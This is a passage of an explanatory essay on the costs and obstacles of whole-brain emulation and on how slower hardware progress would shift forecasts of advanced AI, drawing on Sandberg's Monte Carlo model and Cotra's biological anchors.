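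or about four years. The images would take up an exabyte. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, and its images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or thousands of exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one in ten years would take 30,000 electron microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

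Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the synapses enough to see under a light microscope. One group enlarged a piece of mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, 75 microscopes would need about five years to image a whole mouse brain. Nobody has tried the method on anything close to the size of a human brain.

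### Tracing the wiring

A nerve fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart, and a tracing error in any of them can split the reconstructed fibre in two or join it to the wrong neuron. Software does most of the tracing, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. In 2018, reconstructing one fruit-fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of work. At that rate, the 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain would have taken one person almost 800 working years. Better software allowed the FlyWire project to reconstruct the whole brain with 33 person-years of proofreading, and the results were published in 2024.

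The table compares the main datasets, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. The costs for the worm, fly and mouse are rough because they are the number of neurons multiplied by a typical cost per neuron.

| Dataset | Neurons | Cost | Time | State of the wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | $5 million | 15 years | complete since 1986 |
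| Fruit fly, whole brain | 140,000 | $14 million | about 5 years | complete since 2024 |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | 100,000 | over $10 million, including activity recordings | since 2019 | scanned; completion expected in 2026 |
| Mouse, 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | 120,000 | $120 million to proofread in full | 2016 to 2025 | traced by software; partly proofread |

The mouse sample is about a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain. Software found 523 million synapses in it, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. A mouse neuron has far more branches than a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more to correct. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and its first release included 104 that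 people had fully checked.

Proofreading could soon become much cheaper. Google's PATHFINDER software has learned what real neurons look like from thousands of correct reconstructions, so it can reject implausible joins. Schons reports that this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, instead makes each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 marker proteins, so that software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a damaged or missing section. This made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in a small piece of mouse hippocampus.

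### The cost of mapping a mouse and a human

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. If PATHFINDER reduced the cost of proofreading 80-fold, proofreading would cost $90 million to $260 million. Schons therefore expects the first mouse connectome to cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. His estimate depends on tools that have worked on small samples but that nobody has yet used on a whole mammalian brain.

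For a human brain, Schons multiplies by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. The factor of 1,000 may be too low, because the cost of scanning depends on volume. He also suggests tens of billions of dollars for the first complete human emulation, which is less than his estimate for the first connectome. Both estimates can be right only if mapping gets much cheaper first. Over roughly forty years, the cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165, from $16,500 for the worm to $100 for the fly. To map a human brain for $1 billion, it would have to fall by another factor of 10,000, to about one cent.

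These sums are large for neuroscience, and the field has never coordinated so much spending on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Schons thinks roughly $100 million could pay for a well-tested emulation of an animal with under a million neurons. For small animals, money and coordination may therefore be bigger obstacles than computing power.

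### From wiring to working connections

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, and OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been trying to build a working simulation of the animal since 2011. The most complete attempt is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It models 136 of the 302 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body that zigzags towards a chemical attractant. But its builders could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled a real worm's. BAAIWorm also does not reproduce a living worm's sleep, its search for mates or its ability to learn which smells to avoid.

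A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, and in the worm it doesn't include every route a signal can take. In 2023 researchers activated the neurons in worms' heads with light and measured how the others responded, for 23,433 pairs in total. The signals often reached neurons that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 of these, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounts for them. Electron microscope images also often fail to show gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons and only about 2 nanometres wide.

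The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report, and his colleagues built a model of over 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire connectome. They set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i as

w_ij = s_j × n_ij × W.

Here n_ij is the number of synapses counted in the images, and s_j is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The group chose W, a single number for the whole brain, so that a strong sugar signal made a motor neuron for the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The group could then compare 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 percent were correct.

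This is good evidence that wiring can reveal a lot about function, at least in some circuits. But nearly all the tests involved the feeding and grooming circuits, which scientists already understood well, and the group had used feeding data to set W. The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet simulated a fly's brain with all its neurons firing at their natural background rates.

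Unlimited computing power would let researchers try every possible value for the missing parameters, but many values can fit the same recordings. Suppose a neuron receives input from two others that fire at rates r₁ and r₂, through connections of strength w₁ and w₂, so that its total input is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. If the two always fire at the same rate, the recordings determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, and strengths of 1 and 3 fit as well as 2 and 2. To tell these apart, researchers have to silence one of the two input neurons in a living animal.

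A connectome makes such experiments more manageable. A fly's brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01 percent of them are connected. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, researchers would need to test about two million pairs.

### Recording a whole brain

No one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The usual method, calcium imaging, uses animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active. This method is much slower than the neurons themselves. In the best large study of freely moving worms, researchers recorded about 150 neurons, half the total, less than twice a second for 16 minutes per animal. Individual cells are hard to track because the worm's head swings and its body bends as it crawls. In flies, air-filled breathing tubes in the brain scatter light.

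The larval zebrafish is the most promising animal because it is transparent. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish, about once a second for two hours, as it responded to nine kinds of visual test. They then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Once they finish mapping the wiring, they will have the structure and most of the activity of a single vertebrate brain. If computing power were unlimited, this fish would probably be the best animal to emulate first. But one measurement a second is about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons, and two hours is a very small part of a fish's experience.

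The amount of recording needed is hard to estimate, but one worm study gives some indication. Its best models could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, and doubling the training data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take roughly 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms instead of 284. Collecting that much data is feasible for worms but much harder for mice.

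In a mouse, researchers have recorded at most about a million neurons, roughly 1.4 percent of the brain's total, at two measurements a second. Microscopes can't make out individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, because brain tissue scatters light. In humans, surgeons have recorded up to about a hundred neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible.

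Researchers emulating a mouse or human brain would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from dead tissue. The plan is to learn rules for how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, then apply them to larger brains. Expanded tissue would help, since researchers can stain it to show which receptors and other proteins each synapse has. Schons calls this approach speculative. Many of a worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so rules learned from it might not work in a mammal.

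### Checking the result

Even with complete data, researchers would need a way to tell whether an emulation had worked, but they have not agreed on a standard. Zanichelli and colleagues want models to predict activity they were not fitted to, respond correctly when someone switches neurons on or off, and control a body in a realistic environment.

Matching an animal's neural activity or behaviour is a weak test of emulation on its own, because models that don't copy the brain can pass it. The worm study that predicted neural activity used ordinary machine-learning networks with no wiring diagram. Another group trained an artificial neural network to make a simulated fly walk, fly and turn sharply like a real one, so convincing movement is little evidence that a fly's brain has been emulated. Predicting the effects of switching neurons on and off is a better test because it checks what causes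 the behaviour. It is a stronger test still if the experiment wasn't used to build the model.

Individual differences make the comparison harder. Two genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections. If a model built from one worm behaves differently from another worm, the model may be wrong or the worms may be different. Schons expects the first emulations of larger brains to combine data from many animals and represent no particular individual, which would make them "species generic" in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

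### Where faster computers would help

Several of these tasks also need a lot of computing power. Google used thousands of its AI chips to trace the neurons and synapses in the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and a whole brain has more than a million times that volume. Fitting a model can take far more computing power than running it once, because the program has to run the simulation again after each adjustment. Analysing recordings of many neurons takes a lot of memory. A table of the correlations between every pair of 100,000 neurons takes 80 gigabytes, and its size grows with the square of the number of neurons. For a mouse's 70 million neurons, it would take about 39 petabytes.

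Hardware progress therefore speeds up emulation research even when there is already enough computing power to run the finished model. Its largest effect so far has been on proofreading, where AI now does work that would have taken people centuries. Faster chips do little for the laboratory work, because the time it takes to preserve tissue, make it swell and record from a living animal depends on chemistry and biology. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has tracing.

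Running the models is a smaller problem at first. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest model neurons would take only about 20 of today's graphics processors. Computing power could become the main obstacle later, if researchers get good data on a human brain and find that they have to simulate its electrical currents in detail.

### What incomplete simulations can teach

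Like Markram, Markus Diesmann of Jülich doesn't think researchers have to wait for complete data. His group plans to join models of smaller brain regions into one simulation the size of the human cortex, according to Tangermann.

One reason a full-size network might behave differently from a small one, as Diesmann expects, is that its neurons share a smaller fraction of their inputs. If every neuron in a network of N neurons receives K inputs at random, two neurons share a fraction K/N of their inputs on average. With 10,000 inputs each, they share 10 percent in a network of 100,000 neurons, but only 0.00005 percent in a network of 20 billion. Shared inputs tend to make neurons fire together, so a small network may be more synchronised than a real brain. Network size makes less difference in real brains because neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, which share many inputs however large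 the brain is.

Thomas Nowotny objects that a brain-size simulation is not a simulation of the brain, meaning that such a network would not copy anyone's brain. This conflicts less than it seems to with Diesmann's plan, which is to learn how large networks behave.

Incomplete simulations have already taught researchers something. In 2020 the Allen Institute modelled part of a mouse's visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, most of them simplified. By comparing versions with different wiring, the group predicted how some of the real connections were organised, and independent experiments confirmed some of those predictions. When the model later failed a test of its electrical signals, researchers adjusted the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. This supports Diesmann's view, but the model was small and built from unusually good data. To show that a brain-size network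 is worth the expense, his group would need to find an effect that appears only at full size and confirm it in a real brain.

### Stanford's digital twin

Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to avoid the wiring problem by modeling the human brain directly from recordings of its activity. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers will collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. They will use MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. They will then train an AI model to reproduce the recorded patterns. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

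A similar method has worked on a smaller scale. In 2025 researchers trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it could predict how individual neurons in the visual cortex would respond to films outside its training data. The group could adapt the network's shared core to new mice instead of starting from scratch with each animal. Researchers at Stanford hope to do something comparable for people, but each point in an MRI scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

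The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. One reason for doubt is how little data the scans would contain. At a resolution of one millimetre and one image a second, 14,000 hours of MRI would produce about 0.8 petabytes of raw data, less than the 1.4 petabytes from the single cubic millimetre of human cortex. Stanford's scanner has a higher resolution but is still far too coarse to show synapses. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review in which a team led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argues that a digital twin can only be as faithful as the measurements behind it. The team recommends combining scans of the living person with detailed maps of small pieces of tissue.

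A model may also match a person's scans without reproducing the processes that produced them. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on models of 6,986 people's brains, each divided into 90 regions. For about 2,000 of these people, models fitted to the individual matched that person's scans 12 percent better on average than a group model did. The fitted values also correlated weakly with the amount of grey matter in each region, which the researchers had not used for fitting, so the models had captured something real about the brains. But different combinations of processes could have produced the same scans.

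Without the brain's wiring, Stanford's model would be a simulation and not an emulation, however accurate it became. It could still help predict how a disease will develop or how a patient will respond to treatment. Magnetic stimulation, which can briefly disturb a patch of cortex through the skull, would allow a harder test than predicting more scans. If the model could predict the effects of a disturbance that wasn't in its training data, it would probably have learned something about how the brain works.

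## What a delay would mean for the arrival of advanced AI

How long a hardware slowdown would delay advanced AI depends on how people build it. If they emulate a brain, slower hardware could delay it by decades, but only if the neuroscience is ready before the hardware is. If they have to train a system with as much computation as the brain's example suggests, the delay could be a couple of years or several decades, depending on whether budgets keep growing and algorithms keep improving. Cheaper chips have contributed only a small part of recent progress in the AI that companies are already training, so losing that part alone would probably delay it by months.

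### Sandberg's model of emulation dates

The 2008 roadmap gave one date for each level of detail. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced those dates with a range of probabilities. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, and in each one the program chose:

- a level of detail, usually within about one level of electrophysiology, which sets the computing power required
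- a budget for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for computing power per dollar, fitted to a random sample of past data
- a date within the next 30 years for the start of serious scanning research, followed by about a decade of work on scanning and a much less predictable period of neuroscience.

An emulation arrives when the last requirement is met:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

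If the hardware would be ready in 2060 and the neuroscience in 2075, a ten-year delay in hardware would not postpone the emulation, and a twenty-year delay would postpone it by only five years. If the hardware would be ready last even without a delay, each year of delay would postpone the emulation by a year.

In Sandberg's main version, half of the successful scenarios produce an emulation before 2064, and only 2.4 percent do so before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. He also ran other versions, one with older price data collected by the economist William Nordhaus and one with a different curve. The main and Nordhaus versions both use a curve that eventually levels off, because physics limits how fast a computer can be.

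| Hardware trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Hardware never good enough | Hardware arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% |
| Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | never happens | nearly always |

The median date for emulation is five years earlier in the Nordhaus version, despite its worse hardware, only because Sandberg calculates the median from the scenarios that succeed. Slow hardware turns many late successes into failures, which the median then excludes. If failures were counted, half of the scenarios in the main version would have succeeded by the early 2070s, while the Nordhaus version would never reach half.

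Steady exponential growth gives by far the latest date. Its curve follows the slower average growth of the whole twentieth century, while the curves that eventually level off start with the faster growth of the years around 2000. Slower hardware growth therefore makes the median date about fifty years later.

Recent trends favour the later date. The median scenario in the main version has a dollar buying 7.7 × 10^26 instructions a second in 2100. El Capitan provides about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. If an instruction counts as one operation, performance per dollar would have to double every 1.3 years for the rest of the century. It grew by about 12 percent a year between Frontier and El Capitan. The top of Sandberg's range, 3 × 10^52 instructions a second per dollar in 2100, is even harder to believe. He cites a physical limit of about 10^40 operations a second per kilogram for a computer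 that stores bits in single atoms, so a dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of computer.

The model also treats neuroscience as independent of computing, although faster computers have already sped up the tracing of neurons. It omits the cost of electricity, even though some of its early emulations would need more electricity than the world produced in 2010. Both omissions understate how much slow hardware progress would delay emulation. However, the model requires the emulation to run in real time, and a project that accepted a slower one could finish earlier. Sandberg says that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

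### Whether emulation or other AI comes first

Slower hardware could also change which kind of advanced AI people build first. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen argues that AI built from scratch, meaning software that doesn't copy a brain, needs at most about as much computing as an emulation, and perhaps far less if programmers find methods that evolution missed. A hardware slowdown therefore makes emulation less likely to come first. A slowdown in software research makes it more likely, because better algorithms favour AI built from scratch. If both slow down, the two kinds of AI may arrive later but in the same order.

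Branwen wrote this in 2012, before it was clear how much computing AI built from scratch would use. His conclusion can still hold if emulation needs more computing than that. Suppose emulation requires twelve more doublings of computing power and AI built from scratch requires four. With a doubling every two years, AI arrives in 8 years and emulation in 24. If each doubling takes four years, AI arrives in 16 years and emulation in 48, so the gap grows from 16 years to 32.

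The effect reverses if neuroscience is the bottleneck for emulation. Slower hardware would then delay AI built from scratch but not emulation, narrowing the gap between them. The slowdown would probably have to be very long for emulation to arrive first, though. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on AI forecasting, places current predictions of human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, well before the median date in any version of Sandberg's model.

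People disagree about whether it would be better for emulations or other AI to arrive first. Branwen notes that many regard emulations as untrustworthy and dangerous, which would be a reason to slow hardware. In 2010, Sandberg thought emulations would be easier to keep docile than other AI.

### Cotra's forecast from the brain

Even someone who never expects to emulate a brain can use it to estimate how much computing advanced AI will take. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power. She asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defines as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

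This forecast is in FLOP (single operations) rather than FLOP/s (operations per second), because training is a fixed amount of work that a fast computer can finish in days or a slower one in months. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote, took about 10^23 FLOP.

For a large neural network, Cotra estimates the training computation as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the number of operations the network performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second (three or four words, when reading). Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She put it at about 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in a brain. K·P^α is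 the number of training examples that a network with P parameters needs, according to experiments on smaller networks.

H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. A program that answers customers' phone calls might need only a few seconds or minutes of conversation, while one that plans like a person might not find out for years whether a plan worked. If training takes 10^14 examples and each lasts 1,000 subjective seconds, the total is 10^16 × 10^3 × 10^14 = 10^33 FLOP. If each example lasts a million seconds, about twelve days, the total is 10^36 FLOP. Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty.

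She therefore considered three ranges for H and three other ways of using biology as a guide. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the central estimates and weights.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, with H up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
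| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, with H from 12 days to about 30 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all of these estimates are too low. For the lifetime anchor, Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra sets the anchor ten thousand times higher, partly because machines are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts.

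Cotra then estimated how quickly developers could afford these amounts of computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that about every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation required. In her model, the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's annual output, a ceiling based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

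### How much slower price falls would matter

The model makes it possible to calculate what a hardware slowdown would do. If a training run requires R operations and the largest affordable run has A, the number of doublings still needed is log₂(R/A). Cheaper computing, bigger budgets and better algorithms all contribute, so

years to wait = log₂(R/A) ÷ (1/p + 1/s + 1/a),

where the price halves every p years, spending doubles every s years, and algorithms halve the requirement every a years.

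In 2022 Cotra estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 operations in 2025, as quoted in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. At that price, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10^27 operations, which is the value of A. A would have to double 14.7 times to reach the short-horizon anchor of 10^32 operations. The table shows what happens if the price of computation halves every five years instead of every 2.5.

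| What else improves | Price halves every 2.5 years | Price halves every 5 years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2062 | 2098 | 37 years |
| Algorithms, halving the requirement every 3 years | 2045 | 2053 | 7.5 years |
| Algorithms, and spending that doubles every 2 years | 2037 | 2039 | 2.3 years |

If budgets and algorithms stay fixed, halving the rate at which computing gets cheaper doubles the wait for advanced AI. The same slowdown adds less than a fifth to the wait when budgets are also growing and algorithms improving, because falling prices then account for only about a third of the combined progress and the rest continues as before.

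The delay is longer for harder targets because spending eventually reaches a limit. The medium-horizon anchor is 22.9 doublings away. If American output is $30 trillion and grows by 3 percent a year, spending reaches its limit of 1 percent of output in 2043, at about $500 billion for one training run. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so progress toward the target depends more on better chips. The target is reached in 2044 with the faster fall in prices and in 2050 with the slower one, a delay of six or seven years.

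Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried a similar change with the full model. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier contests. Their predictions implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. Those inputs move Cotra's median from 2050 to about 2090. Slow growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input.

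The superforecasters' spending estimate was already too low when Hadshar wrote. They had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that a run had cost more than that by 2023. The superforecasters also did not accept the model's conclusion, which was a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 based on their own inputs. When the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was less than 4 percent.

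### How Cotra's forecast changed

When Cotra announced her report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its estimates as "very much in flux". *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave her original probability of transformative AI by 2036 as about 15 percent and moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

Part of the revision concerned hardware. A new Nvidia chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used for her estimate, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using about half of their chips' theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these corrections make computation 6 to 14 times cheaper. At the rates in the worked example, that brings the date forward by only two or three years, so most of the ten-year change must have come from other considerations.

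Cotra's largest error concerned how quickly algorithms improve. She relied mainly on a study of programs that recognise objects in photographs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow task with a clear score. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the study instead understated progress on the most advanced models, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while researchers working on those models still had many.

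The essay compares the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025, collected by John Crox. "Effective" computing, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth assumed in Cotra's model and a 2023 version by Tom Davidson. Algorithms improved threefold a year instead of about 1.3-fold. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close to the measured values. Davidson's version, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, originally gave a median of 2043. With the measured rates, it gives 2030.

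With the measured rates, growth is 10.7-fold a year, and the 14.7 doublings in the worked example take 4.3 years. Halving the rate at which prices fall adds only about three months, because falling prices now account for a much smaller share of the total growth.

### Objections to using the brain as a yardstick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, rejected this approach. He saw no reason why the computation in a brain, or in evolution, should determine how much a very different machine needs. He also expected someone to discover a better method long before 2050, and thought this wouldn't look like steady improvement in algorithms. The improvement has been fairly steady so far, which favours Cotra. But Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than hers, and a faster route to advanced AI would make the brain's computing power even less relevant.

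Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but thought the method was still useful. His reply, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, treats training one enormous network as a brute-force way to make advanced AI. The year in which this becomes affordable is a rough latest date, because someone may find an easier way sooner. This is a reasonable defence, but a hardware slowdown would then move only the latest date and might not affect when advanced AI actually arrives.

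The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually be cheap enough for anything, even repeating evolution. This is fair for the highest anchors. The evolution anchor is about 45 doublings beyond a $1 billion run in 2025, and higher spending could supply only about nine of them before reaching its ceiling. The objection is weaker for the lower anchors, since the worked example reaches 10^32 by 2039 even if prices fall much more slowly.

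The range of possible requirements is so wide that the results depend heavily on judgement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* puts it at more than 20 orders of magnitude and notes that Cotra spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and budgets. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her own conservative and aggressive assumptions gave 2 percent and 45 percent chances of transformative AI by 2036. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, added that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price and algorithm trends. Drawing them from a range, as Sandberg's model did with hardware, would have given more weight to very early dates.

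Progress in AI has since narrowed the plausible values of H. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that by early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but were not yet transformative. It cites a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI will need to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it can greatly speed up its own development. A few weeks is about two million seconds, slightly above Cotra's medium range. The two measures correspond only loosely, because the length of task a system can complete isn't the same as the length of the examples it learned from.

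### What a slowdown would do to current AI

Companies train today's most advanced AI mostly in their own data centres, with chips they buy or rent for that purpose, so a late supercomputer at a national laboratory doesn't delay that training. Slower improvement in chips would delay it, and the growth rates above allow a rough estimate of how much.

Epoch AI's figure of 10.7-fold annual growth is the product of a 3.6-fold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms. The increase in computation comes from bigger budgets, longer training runs and cheaper chips. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, cheaper chips contribute a factor of about 1.3 a year. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to make the progress that would otherwise take five years.

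| What happens | Annual growth in effective computing | Time for five years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 10.7-fold | 5 years |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | 8.1-fold | 5.7 years |
| Budgets and training times stop growing | 4.0-fold | 8.6 years |
| Only algorithms improve | 3.0-fold | 10.8 years |

If chip prices stopped improving entirely, progress over five years would therefore be delayed by about eight months, while an end to budget growth would delay it by more than three and a half years. This agrees with Hadshar's result that spending matters more than prices.

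The table probably understates the importance of hardware. It assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but researchers need computing power to train the models on which they test new algorithms. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind today's AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them. Companies may also be less willing to increase their budgets if the computing power they get per dollar stops rising. If chips stopped improving in operations per watt as well, electricity would limit the size of data centres even for companies with plenty of money.

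In the longer run, better chips matter more. Training runs can't keep getting longer, since a run of several years would be obsolete before it finished, and budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. More spending can make up for slow progress in chips if advanced AI needs only a few more years of growth in computing power, but if it needs several decades, progress will depend mainly on hardware and algorithms.

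Branwen proposed regulating chip factories as a way to delay emulation and favour AI built from scratch, but AI built from scratch now uses the most advanced chips too. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* concluded that, if computing is the main constraint on AI, governments could slow AI by controlling the factories. By the estimates above, a limit on better chips would do little in the first few years, while a limit on the number of chips would take effect much sooner, because it would stop companies from buying more with bigger budgets.

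### The exascale delay as a test

The late arrival of exascale computing looks like a natural test of whether missed hardware milestones delay AI. Frontier reached exascale seven years after DARPA's target date, and AI progress sped up in the meantime. The fastest supercomputer became about a thousand times faster between 2008 and 2022. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, the computation used to train AI had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010. That may be too high, because later analysis cited by Hadshar found a doubling about every six months, or a factor of about 17 million over twelve years. Even the lower figure is far more than the growth in supercomputer speed.

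AI developers didn't need an exascale machine because they could spread the work over time. A computer that sustained 100 petaflops in low precision would finish GPT-3's 10^23 operations in

10^23 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds,

or about twelve days. With three months to spare, 13 petaflops would be enough. Nothing in this calculation changes when the fastest computer in the world passes an exaflop.

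The test is good evidence that AI could advance without an exascale computer, but only weak evidence that it didn't need better hardware. Exascale was late mainly because DARPA's date was unrealistic. Efficiency kept improving at close to its usual rate, so AI developers never faced a real hardware slowdown. The accelerators that made Frontier possible came from the same line of development as AI chips, and much slower improvement in them would have delayed both exascale computing and AI.

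AI now also affects supercomputing, since the AI companies' demand for components that ITPro describes is holding back new supercomputers. A scientific computer may therefore be late because AI is growing quickly, and anyone who treats the TOP500 as an indicator of AI progress could mistake that growth for a slowdown.

### Hardware that accumulates while software lags

A delay can also change how suddenly advanced AI arrives. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) began with a common argument that human-level AI should arrive before 2060. It holds that computers will soon be cheap and as powerful as the brain, and that programmers will then work out how to make them intelligent within about two decades. Critics usually doubt the second step, because programmers could have fast hardware and still not know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg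 asked what would follow if the critics were right.

Sandberg explained their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010). ("Singularity" here means a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly.) Computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had improved much less. He suggested that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so ten thousand researchers working for a year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years.

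If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need the largest computer anyone can afford, leaving no capacity for more copies. Its influence can grow only as fast as people build more computers. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones. Forecasters call this surplus computing power a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that an early transition should be gradual and a late one abrupt, and that it is hard to argue consistently for one that is both late and gradual.

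Suppose that in 2030 the hardware for one human-level AI costs $1 billion, and that its price halves every 2.5 years. If the software isn't ready until 2055, $1 billion will by then buy enough hardware for about a thousand copies instead of one. If the price halves every five years, it will buy enough for only 32. A software delay therefore increases the overhang, but by less if hardware improves slowly. This is why Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, though he doubted that anyone would want to do it.

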